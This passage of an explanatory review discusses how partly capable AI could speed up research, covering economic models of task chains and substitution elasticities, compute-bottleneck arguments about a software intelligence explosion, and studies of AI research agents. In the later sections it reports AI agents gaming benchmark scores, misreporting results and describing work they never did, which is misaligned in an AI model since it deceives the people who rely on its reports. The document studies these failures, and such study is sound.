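People may also need to keep doing a task to stay good at related ones. For example, a scientist might continue to clean some data by hand because it helps her notice when a result looks wrong. *Workflows and Automation* presents an economic model of this kind of learning. In the model, automating the first few tasks in a closely related group adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them to maintain their skill at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks then brings a larger gain.

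### Chains of AI steps

So far, each machine has worked separately. But AI can also do several steps in a row without anyone looking at the results in between. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls this an AI chain. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, AI fetches the data, analyses them and drafts a report, and the data scientist checks only the draft before presenting it.

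If the check shows that the chain has failed, the AI tries again. Let t be the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the final output once, and let q₁ to qₘ be the chances that the AI succeeds at each step. The expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

This has the same product of qualities as Kremer's model, but here unreliability costs people time rather than ruining the output. For twenty equally reliable steps, the formula gives these numbers of checks:

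| Success at each step | All twenty succeed | Average checks, one at the end of each attempt | Average checks, one after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 87 | 25 |
| 90% | 12% | 8.2 | 22 |
| 95% | 36% | 2.8 | 21 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 | 20 |

A chain that fails almost two-thirds of the time can therefore still save people most of the checking. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a single long chain is a poor choice, but four chains of five steps would need only about 12 checks on average.

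Checking only at the end can also make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does faster. Suppose instructing AI and checking its work takes 10 minutes, whether it does one step or several in a row. A person can do the middle step of three in 8 minutes, while AI succeeds at it 90% of the time and always succeeds at the other two. For the middle step alone, AI would take about 11 minutes on average, including retries, so a person is faster. But if a person does that step, AI has to be instructed and checked separately for the first and third steps, and all three take 28 minutes instead of about 11.

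A step that AI can't do has the opposite effect. Any chain that includes it fails, so a person has to check the AI's work up to that point, do the step by hand and start another chain. How much this matters depends on where such steps fall in the sequence.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a job of twenty steps, each of which takes 5 units of time by hand or 1 unit to manage with AI. AI always succeeds at half of the steps and succeeds only 10% of the time at the other half. The whole job takes 100 units by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, using AI for the easy ones reduces this to 60. If all the easy steps come first, AI can do them as one chain that takes 1 unit to manage, and the total falls to 51. The gain therefore depends on the order of the steps as well as the share that is automated.

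They also test the theory on data about how people in different occupations use AI. Steps that AI carries out tend to occur next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, those in which these steps are more scattered use AI for fewer of them. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in an occupation where it does the neighbouring steps. These findings fit the theory, but the evidence is indirect. The data cover occupations in general rather than research, and a GPT model generated the order of the steps.

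The theory also assumes that a person can recognise a failure from the final output, and that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step. Both assumptions are often false in research. A well-written report with neat graphs may give no sign that the AI discarded a third of the data at the beginning. Finding out means going back through the intermediate steps, which takes up much of the time saved.

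Repeating a chain must also take little time and money, as it usually does for computer code but not for animal studies. In a variant of his model, Kremer lets workers detect mistakes between stages so they don't waste more work on a defective product. Rembrandt, for instance, painted the face and hands only if his assistants' work on the rest of the figure was acceptable. In this variant, the best workers do the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more valuable work. Drug researchers test compounds in cells before animals for a similar reason. A single check at the end would save them some time, but they would spend far more on animal studies of compounds that were never going to work.

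### When failures do little harm

A research field can make progress even if some projects fail because one step went wrong. If five teams independently attempt the twenty-step project, each with 95% reliability per step, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 82% for a single team with 99% reliability per step.

Teams can also take different routes. Benzell says the space shuttle was once the only way to reach space, but now there are two or three ways with different weak links. He and Fradkin find O-ring production most convincing for individual workers and less so for whole economies, which have more ways to substitute, especially over long periods. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a model of income differences between countries in which inputs to production are complements but consumers easily switch between final products, so the most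 productive producers matter disproportionately. Research seems to have a similar structure, with complementary steps inside a project and some competition between projects.

Rare successes matter even more directly in the search for ideas. Suppose one method always produces an idea worth 20, while another has a 10% chance of producing an idea worth 100 and otherwise produces nothing. For a single attempt, the reliable method is twice as good on average. But if a laboratory can make ten attempts and keep only the best idea, the unreliable method gives an average of about 65, while the reliable one still gives 20. So an AI that proposes hypotheses can be wrong most of the time and still be very useful, if bad hypotheses are easy to reject.

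Kellogg Insight's *AI's perfection problem* (2026) describes a related argument by Northwestern University professors Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi. They think failed attempts, duplicated effort and divergent approaches are sources of discovery, and that AI systems which run research from beginning to end could produce more results while exploring less. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, and cheap AI labour could just as well allow more unusual attempts. But the argument is a good reason not to judge every research task by how rarely it fails.

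The O-ring model fits best where failures do serious harm or are hard to detect. A laboratory can discard a bad hypothesis after an afternoon's work, but it can't undo a dosing error in a clinical trial. If it doesn't notice that a result is false, other researchers may spend years building on that result.

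## How strongly do human tasks limit the rest?

How many researchers a partly capable AI adds depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If AI could do 90% of the tasks and supply unlimited labour, an organisation of 1,000 people could do as much research as 100,000 people without AI at σ = 0.5, and as much as 100 million at σ = 0.8. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. The available estimates come from research teams, the whole American economy and AI companies' spending, and most measure something other than the elasticity in the formula.

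### Three elasticities

People who ask how easily AI can substitute for researchers may have any of these questions in mind:

- Can more work on one research task make up for less work on another? A drug team might ask whether better computer predictions would let it run fewer animal studies.
- Can AI replace a person on the same task? The team might ask whether an hour of AI coding is as good as an hour of a programmer's time.
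- Can research labour make up for a lack of computing power? An AI company might ask whether more careful planning would let it run fewer experiments.

The formula for the ceiling uses the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which σ denotes throughout. Tadepalli assumes perfect substitution within the tasks AI can do and leaves out computing power for experiments.

We can infer little about σ, the elasticity between tasks, from a high elasticity within a task. A laboratory may be able to replace a programmer's hours with AI hours one for one and still be unable to make up for a missing toxicity test by writing more code.

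Comparing an organisation's total AI labour with its total human labour can also mislead. Tadepalli shows that if AI does a fixed set of tasks and people do the rest, the elasticity between the two totals equals σ. But if AI gets cheaper and also learns new tasks, the organisation hands over more of its work and spends more on AI relative to people. Someone who saw only the totals might then conclude that AI substitutes easily for people, even if the remaining human tasks were as indispensable as before.

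### Strong and weak teammates

The estimate closest to σ comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which Jones uses to support his preferred value. For each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, they estimated what kind of average of team members' individual records best predicts the success of the team's work. They measured both the records and the success by citations.

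In every field, the weaker members counted for more than they would in an ordinary average. For the median field, the best fit was close to the harmonic mean, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. Suppose two co-authors have individual records of 10 and 40 citations. The ordinary average is 25, but the harmonic mean is 16. Quadrupling the stronger author's record to 160 would raise the harmonic mean only to about 19, while doubling the weaker author's to 20 would raise it to about 27.

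Jones acknowledges that the study varied the people in a team rather than the machines, but thinks the same principles apply. If each team member does a different task, the study measures the elasticity between tasks, σ, because a weak member means a badly done task. But if a strong member redoes a weak member's analysis, the team suffers less than it would from a badly done task that no one else could do, so the true σ is lower than the estimate.

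Other errors could make the estimate of σ too low. A famous scientist may work with a student on a minor project that gets few citations because it is minor. The method would partly attribute the low citation count to the student's weak record. Teams do not form at random, so better data on more teams would not remove this problem.

*Teams* (2021) uses a different statistical method, which sorts people into types by productivity and allows each combination of types to have its own average output. It also finds signs that inventors complement each other. Two inventors of the most productive type produced much more together than two of the low or middle types. The pattern was clearer among economists than among inventors. These results support the view that σ is below 1 for teammates, but they don't provide a value to use in the formula.

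### Where 0.61 comes from

Lacking a direct estimate of σ, Tadepalli takes the value 0.61 from *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the world economy.

Erdil and colleagues based this value on a 2019 meta-analysis of how easily capital, such as machinery and buildings, replaces labour in the United States. For the economy as a whole, the meta-analysis put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. They converted both ends of this range to the parameter that Benjamin Jones calls θ, took the midpoint and used −0.65, which corresponds to σ = 0.61. (The exact midpoint is −0.69, or σ = 0.59.)

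The 0.61 figure describes capital and labour in general, and it may not fit research tasks. When wages rise, businesses buy machines to do some of their workers' tasks. Over the long run, this makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks themselves are, so 0.61 may be too high. But research might be more flexible than the average business, in which case 0.61 would be too low.

The width of the range matters more than its midpoint because, with 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 66 times the human workforce at σ = 0.45 and about 49 million times at σ = 0.87. Two other models of AI and economic growth use 0.5 and 0.67, but Tadepalli notes that these values also draw on estimates for capital and labour. Their similarity to 0.61 is therefore not independent evidence.

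This uncertainty matters little for some questions. Tadepalli is mainly interested in a *software intelligence explosion*, an acceleration of AI progress that sustains itself without more hardware or more human researchers. In his simulations, learning the exact value of σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs. An explosion requires AI labour to get cheaper fast enough and AI to take over human tasks fast enough. With his central estimates for the other inputs, AI takes over tasks fast enough even at σ = 0, because he assumes that the human-only share keeps shrinking. σ matters far more to an organisation that wants to know what an AI with a given automated share is worth.

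### Labour and computing power in AI companies

Even if AI could do every human research task, a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold back AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far research labour can make up for such a shortage. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

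Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how much more computing power companies use per researcher when it gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the relative price falls to a tenth, a company uses about three times as much computing power per researcher with an elasticity of 0.5, and a hundred times as much with an elasticity of 2. Their estimate of 2.58 would make labour and computing power good substitutes.

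As AI models get larger, experiments may have to get larger too to be informative about them. So they then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

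The same data can support both answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose computing power falls to a tenth of its old price, wages stay the same, and a company buys 100 times as much computing power per researcher. This implies an elasticity of 2. Now suppose the company's training runs have also grown a hundredfold. A large experiment needs 100 times as much computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. If the company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, the implied elasticity is zero.

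Whitfill and Wu have somewhat better data for raw computing power than for the other measure. But they point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the result, and doing so changes it completely.

The near-zero estimate has a serious problem of its own. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each company's research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments. Once the analysis accounts for the size of training runs, the ratio of computing power to staff varies only with the number of staff.

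The staff numbers include operations and product roles, and many of the wages are estimates based on job postings and salary websites. With only four companies, better statistical methods cannot do much to correct these problems. The study is useful mainly because it shows how much the elasticity depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If they can, 2.58 may be the more relevant figure, and if they cannot, the elasticity may be close to zero. Neither figure is an estimate of σ, and using 2.58 as one would remove the ceiling.

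### What cheap computing can show

Benjamin Jones also has indirect arguments for strong bottlenecks. One is that failure at a single critical task often ruins a whole research project, which implies that σ is at most 1. However, this does not help to choose a value below 1, because in the formula a project with no work on one task produces nothing whether σ is 0.1 or 0.9.

Cheap computing did not transform economics or particle physics, which is another argument that human tasks strongly limit the rest. Matrix inversion was too minor a task to be a good test, but calculation may have been a much larger part of the work in some other fields. If a field spent 20% of its budget on calculation and computers then made calculation a million times cheaper, progress under Jones's equations would become about 16 times as fast at σ = 1, 2.8 times at σ = 0.8 and 1.6 times at σ = 0.5.

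A sixteenfold acceleration would be easy to notice, but a 1.6-fold acceleration would be very hard to tell from a 2.8-fold one, especially if it happened over fifty years. So the argument is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1 in such fields, but weak evidence that it is 0.5 rather than 0.8.

New uses of computers weaken the test further. Besides doing their old calculations at lower cost, scientists did many that nobody would have attempted by hand, and most of these were probably less valuable than the ones considered worth doing by hand. A million times as many calculations might therefore be only a hundred times as useful. Even with σ = 1, progress would then become only about 2.5 times as fast, close to the prediction for σ = 0.8 above.

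Computers could also have made researchers in a field several times as productive without visibly speeding up progress, if ideas were getting harder to find at the same time, as happened in chip-making. To use this kind of evidence properly, an economist would have to know how fast the field would have progressed without computers.

### Forethought's case for weaker bottlenecks

The research organisations Epoch AI and Forethought have disagreed about whether a shortage of computing power would prevent a software intelligence explosion. Epoch's argument relies on a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was 0.7. If the elasticity between labour and computing power in AI research is similar, Epoch argued, an explosion would stop before making AI software ten times as efficient.

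Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument that limited computing power would cap the speed of AI research. It assumes that labour and computing power have equal weight in that research. If computing power is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.7, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make progress only about six times as fast. Across the range of economists' estimates of this elasticity, the maximum is between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

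Forethought considers a maximum speed below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, because very abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. It therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But this estimate depends on a guess about the maximum speed. A guess of 5 would give an elasticity of 0.7, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could reasonably take this position.

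A better argument is that substitution gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers may have too few machines for them, but over several years it can change its methods to make use of them. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is why labour and capital seem to be better substitutes in the long run than in the short run. Forethought adds that AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

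Two considerations limit how much this should raise an estimate of σ. The range of 0.45 to 0.87 behind the *GATE* value already refers to the long run, and it is still below 1. Reorganisation also often removes the need for a human task, for example by replacing an animal study with a reliable simulation. In Tadepalli's formula, that raises the automated share and leaves σ unchanged. If a forecast includes both a rising automated share and a higher σ because of better methods, it could easily count the same improvement twice.

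Forethought also points out that economists' estimates describe what happens when there are more workers, not when workers become smarter or think faster. It cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. The objection to using manufacturing data is sensible, though eight guesses are not strong evidence for any particular number. The objection also applies to σ, because the formula treats better work on a task as equivalent to more of it.

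The two sides also disagree about which experiments matter. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same computers. A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that these need more and more computing power. But AI algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though, according to Forethought, the number of such experiments that the world's computers could run has fallen.

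This is good evidence that research doesn't need researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with far more labour, because AI companies were hiring quickly during much of that period. OpenAI's staff, for instance, has more than doubled each year since late 2022. The extra researchers may have made up for having fewer large experiments, but the next thousandfold increase in labour may not help nearly as much.

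Finally, Forethought argues that there are several ways to improve AI, and that developers need only one that does not depend heavily on computing power. They might run small experiments, or build better software around existing models. The argument seems right for a goal as broad as better AI, but it is less persuasive for goals with only one accepted route, such as showing that a drug is safe in people.

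Forethought concludes that computing power probably would not stop an explosion early on, but could well stop one later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements within a single year would be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training. It calls the analysis a rough research note and says it could change its mind.

### From twofold to thousandfold changes

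Forethought's most important objection applies to every estimate discussed so far. In studies of labour and capital, the ratio between the two often varies only about twofold, but AI could increase the labour on some research tasks a thousandfold or more.

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, all tasks start with the same amount of labour, and people stay on the tasks they already do. If the labour on the automated half increases, research input rises to these multiples of its original level:

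| Increase in labour on automated tasks | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |

The predictions are so close after a twofold increase that only very precise data on research output could tell them apart, but after a thousandfold increase they differ by a factor of up to 16. So an estimate can fit the available data very well and still be useless for predicting the effects of abundant AI labour.

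The elasticity may also change as labour increases. The usual formulas assume it stays the same whether labour doubles or grows a thousandfold, and Forethought says economists use them mainly because they are mathematically convenient. Real tasks could be fairly easy to substitute at first and nearly impossible to substitute later. For example, a drug team with better computer predictions can drop half of its animal studies more safely than it can drop the last remaining study.

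The gain from partial automation also depends on whether people can switch to the tasks that AI cannot do. *GATE* lets its users choose between two extremes, in which workers either move freely to those tasks or do not move at all. The default is free movement, which Erdil and colleagues warn may overstate the effects of AI. They find that the choice usually makes only a modest difference to growth in the whole economy. But in their model, automation continues until AI can do everything, and then it no longer matters whether people can move. A laboratory whose AI stayed at 90% of tasks for several years would remain far below the formula's ceiling if its specialists could not switch.

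A laboratory may gain little from AI in its first year because tasks are strong complements or because people have not yet moved. An economist who ignored the second possibility would underestimate σ.

### Measuring σ directly

An experiment could avoid many of these problems by changing the amount of labour on only some tasks. Machine-learning research would suit this, because projects can take days rather than years and a computer can score many of the results.

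The organisers would give many teams the same problem and the same computing power for experiments. They would first list the project's tasks and identify which ones AI can do without a person. The people in each team would work a fixed number of hours, doing only the tasks that AI can't do alone. The organisers would randomly assign some teams 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much AI labour as others. If AI could do half the tasks, the results should resemble one of the columns in the table above.

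A model that scores twice as high does not necessarily take twice as much research, so the experiment would need a second set of teams, of different sizes and without AI, to convert scores into numbers of researchers. If four people with AI did as well as twelve without it, the organisers could count the team of four as twelve effective researchers.

They would also have to make sure that the extra copies of the AI were not just repeating each other's work. If a thousand copies produced only a few more distinct ideas than ten did, the results would level off even if the human tasks were not a bottleneck. They could avoid this problem by keeping AI labour high and doubling the human hours in some teams. With AI labour at 1,000 times its starting level, this should raise research input by about 100% at σ = 0.5, 79% at σ = 0.8 and 41% at σ = 1.

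Some teams could be allowed to redesign the project and divide the tasks differently, while others kept to the original list. Comparing their results would show how far better methods can weaken the bottlenecks, at least over the length of the experiment. If the organisers also varied the computing power, they could estimate separately how easily labour can replace computing, without having to guess at companies' wages and budgets. The large teams without AI would probably cost the most, since the organisers would have to pay skilled researchers to do work that AI could have done.

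## Which stages of research can AI do?

The value of a partly capable AI depends on σ and on the share of research tasks it can automate, and estimating that share requires knowing which tasks AI can already do. One test in the summer of 2026 covered nearly every stage of a project except physical laboratory work. AI agents did all the programming, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote two papers, which experts firmly rejected.

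### Six days on someone else's question

For this test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

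Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate allowance of computing power for experiments. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one submission a 2 and the other a 1. They thought the choice of data and experiments was poorly justified, saw little that was new, and found the writing very hard to follow.

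These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsher than strangers. Two questions are a tiny sample, and the core team disclose that they were already sceptical of imminent runaway AI progress. However, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, and most of the same problems recurred when the team repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

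### The literature and the question

The agents' literature reviews impressed both sets of authors, but the agents' finished papers discussed earlier research only superficially. They cited 36 and 16 works, while the authors' own papers cited 69 and 52. AI can apparently find and summarise relevant work without a person, but it has more trouble using that work in an argument.

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether AI can choose a good research question, because people set the question, or at least the topic, in all the recent tests. The nearest evidence is about narrowing a topic. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* gave agents a general direction and the papers that the human researchers had cited, then compared the agents' ideas with the published work item by item. Counting only the idea closest to each paper, the agents fully matched 42%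 of the items about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, because newer ones might have seen the papers in training.

Working with AI may also improve people's own proposals. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), proposals by a person working with AI scored higher on correctness and soundness than proposals by two people. But the two kinds of team addressed the same question in only one of 20 cases, so their choice of questions may explain some of the difference.

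### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts often rate AI's research ideas well at first, but less well once someone has tested them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who did not know which ideas came from AI then scored the finished work from 1 to 10.

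Before the experiments, other reviewers had given the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. Scores for the AI ideas clearly fell further, but the final difference was not statistically significant. The researchers spent an average of about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas, which could explain part of the fall.

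Newer systems can test their own ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes one that implements hundreds of AI-generated ideas in parallel. With two Claude models from the 4.5 generation, it ran over 90% of the ideas for training a language model from scratch. Ideas that run may still be useless, but AI can now find out which ones are without taking up a researcher's time.

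*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how much research AI agents can do when a computer can score the results. The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and posted the score for the others to see.

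For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The improvements also carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to larger models.

But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that AI can carry out the whole cycle of proposing, testing and improving methods for this kind of problem, but not that a typical AI idea is better than a typical human one. Making many attempts is cheap, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and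 the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

AI ideas also tend to resemble each other. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI-generated ideas spanned a range 7.5% narrower than human papers from the same research areas. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* found that 78% of the agents' ideas mainly combined elements of the papers they had read. On one of Chen and colleagues' problems, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique. This similarity did not noticeably hurt the agents' scores, but it could matter more if a whole field relied on such agents.

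### Designing the experiments

Agents can design good experiments when they quickly learn how well each one worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents looked for ways for a weaker AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

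The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had no such score. They began with hypotheses much like the original authors' early ones, but tested them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on a hypothesis when its first results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

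Agents also tend to make conventional choices. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, agents given a human research idea wrote experiment plans that scored 0.36 out of 1 for similarity to the human plan. They scored highest on the general aim of the experiments (0.52) and lowest on the set-up (0.31). These scores don't measure the quality of the plans. The agents often used common models and standard measures instead of fitting the experiment to the question.

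### Working in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical experiments is about AI as an adviser. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no written protocols or training in the techniques.

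Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The margin of error for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

AI seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Those with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range included no effect.

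The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for molecular cloning, which involves joining pieces of DNA. Newer models may give better cloning advice. The trial doesn't show how much AI would help experienced technicians or how well it could direct laboratory robots.

### Code and data analysis

Coding and analysis are the stages that AI can most clearly do alone. Kirgis and colleagues' agents managed their own computers, fixed failing hardware set-ups and ran all their experiments. They needed a person's help with only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve.

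CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can do a common research task: reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this success was real. It found 15 tasks with errors and 20 in which an agent could take a shortcut to the answer. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 100%, and the next four agents each scored 97.4%. Two agents also scored 100% on a separate set of 19 tasks, most of them from engineering and physics, which the original benchmark had not covered.

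Reproducing the benchmark's papers is easier than checking the literature at large. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks come from a collection biased towards projects that are already reproducible. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment on reproducing the results of 20 papers, and people with an agent took about half as long as people without one. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI were still unfinished at the three-hour limit.

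On narrow problems with a clear measure of success, AI is now far ahead of people. In a standard Anthropic test, the company's models speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Their average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a similar gain in real training is unlikely.

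Scores are lower on scientists' own workflows, but they are rising fast. Terminal-Bench-Science contains 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 30% of them. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, completes 68.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 completes 63.3%.

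Scores can also depend on who runs the test. Buntz (2026) notes in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* that Anthropic reported 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the same leaderboard gives it 40%. Buntz also mentions that the public version of Fable 5.1 passes some life-science requests to the weaker Opus 5, which might explain part of the difference.

### Drawing conclusions and writing them up

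Scientists also have to decide whether their data are reliable and what conclusions the data support. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested 13 combinations of models and agent software on 98 tasks of this kind, many of them with raw or flawed data. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57 out of 100. Agents often had trouble combining different types of evidence and noticing their own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the work, without being told which model had produced it. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

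Kirgis and colleagues' agents drew overly broad conclusions. One agent found that a few signals from inside a prediction model failed to detect unfamiliar data, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

Inc. Russia reports that in a test at Carnegie Mellon University, nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because they described work that the systems had not done.

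GPT-6 Astra judged that test and also competed in it, producing the most papers without violations, 11 out of 15. Human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no invented results in their agents' final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.

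AI writes up research better when people have already done the rest of the work. Agents that received a human team's idea, plan and findings produced papers that scored 0.65 for similarity to the original, well above the scores for ideas and plans. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had to explain their own muddled projects, and reviewers gave their papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, while the human paper had 15.

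### Checking the work

AI reviewers can find many of the faults that experts find. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, they criticised the hand-picked data and the overly broad conclusions, as the human reviewers later did. But they listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Since both papers were bad, the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

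AI may misjudge research. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers. AI is also bad at judging its own answers. In reliability tests by Nadgir and colleagues, agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

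AI is more useful for checking code. Anthropic estimates that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That makes AI review a valuable second check, but someone still has to find the rest of the bugs.

### Why AI is good at some stages and bad at others

AI does some research tasks well and fails at others, the same "jagged frontier" that Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in their experiment on consulting work. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than 28 researchers at reducing bad behaviour in language models, but failed to write an acceptable paper on either of two other machine-learning questions.

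The main difference was probably feedback. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after every half-hour of training and could keep whatever raised it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score that measured their progress towards answering their question. They got AI reviews, but a rejection doesn't show which of many possible changes would help, and sometimes the right response is to start again.

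A score is useful only if it measures the right thing. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve their scores on a single benchmark instead of several, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most often, agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks with no clear standard of success, AI could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice.

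Long tasks are harder as well. Anthropic cites measurements of the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 50% of the time. It grew from about four minutes for Anthropic's best model of March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A six-day project is much longer than that. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gradually stopped following instructions that they had acknowledged at the start, such as how long to explore. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by splitting their 48-hour runs into a series of short tasks, each in a fresh session with notes on what the agent had already tried.

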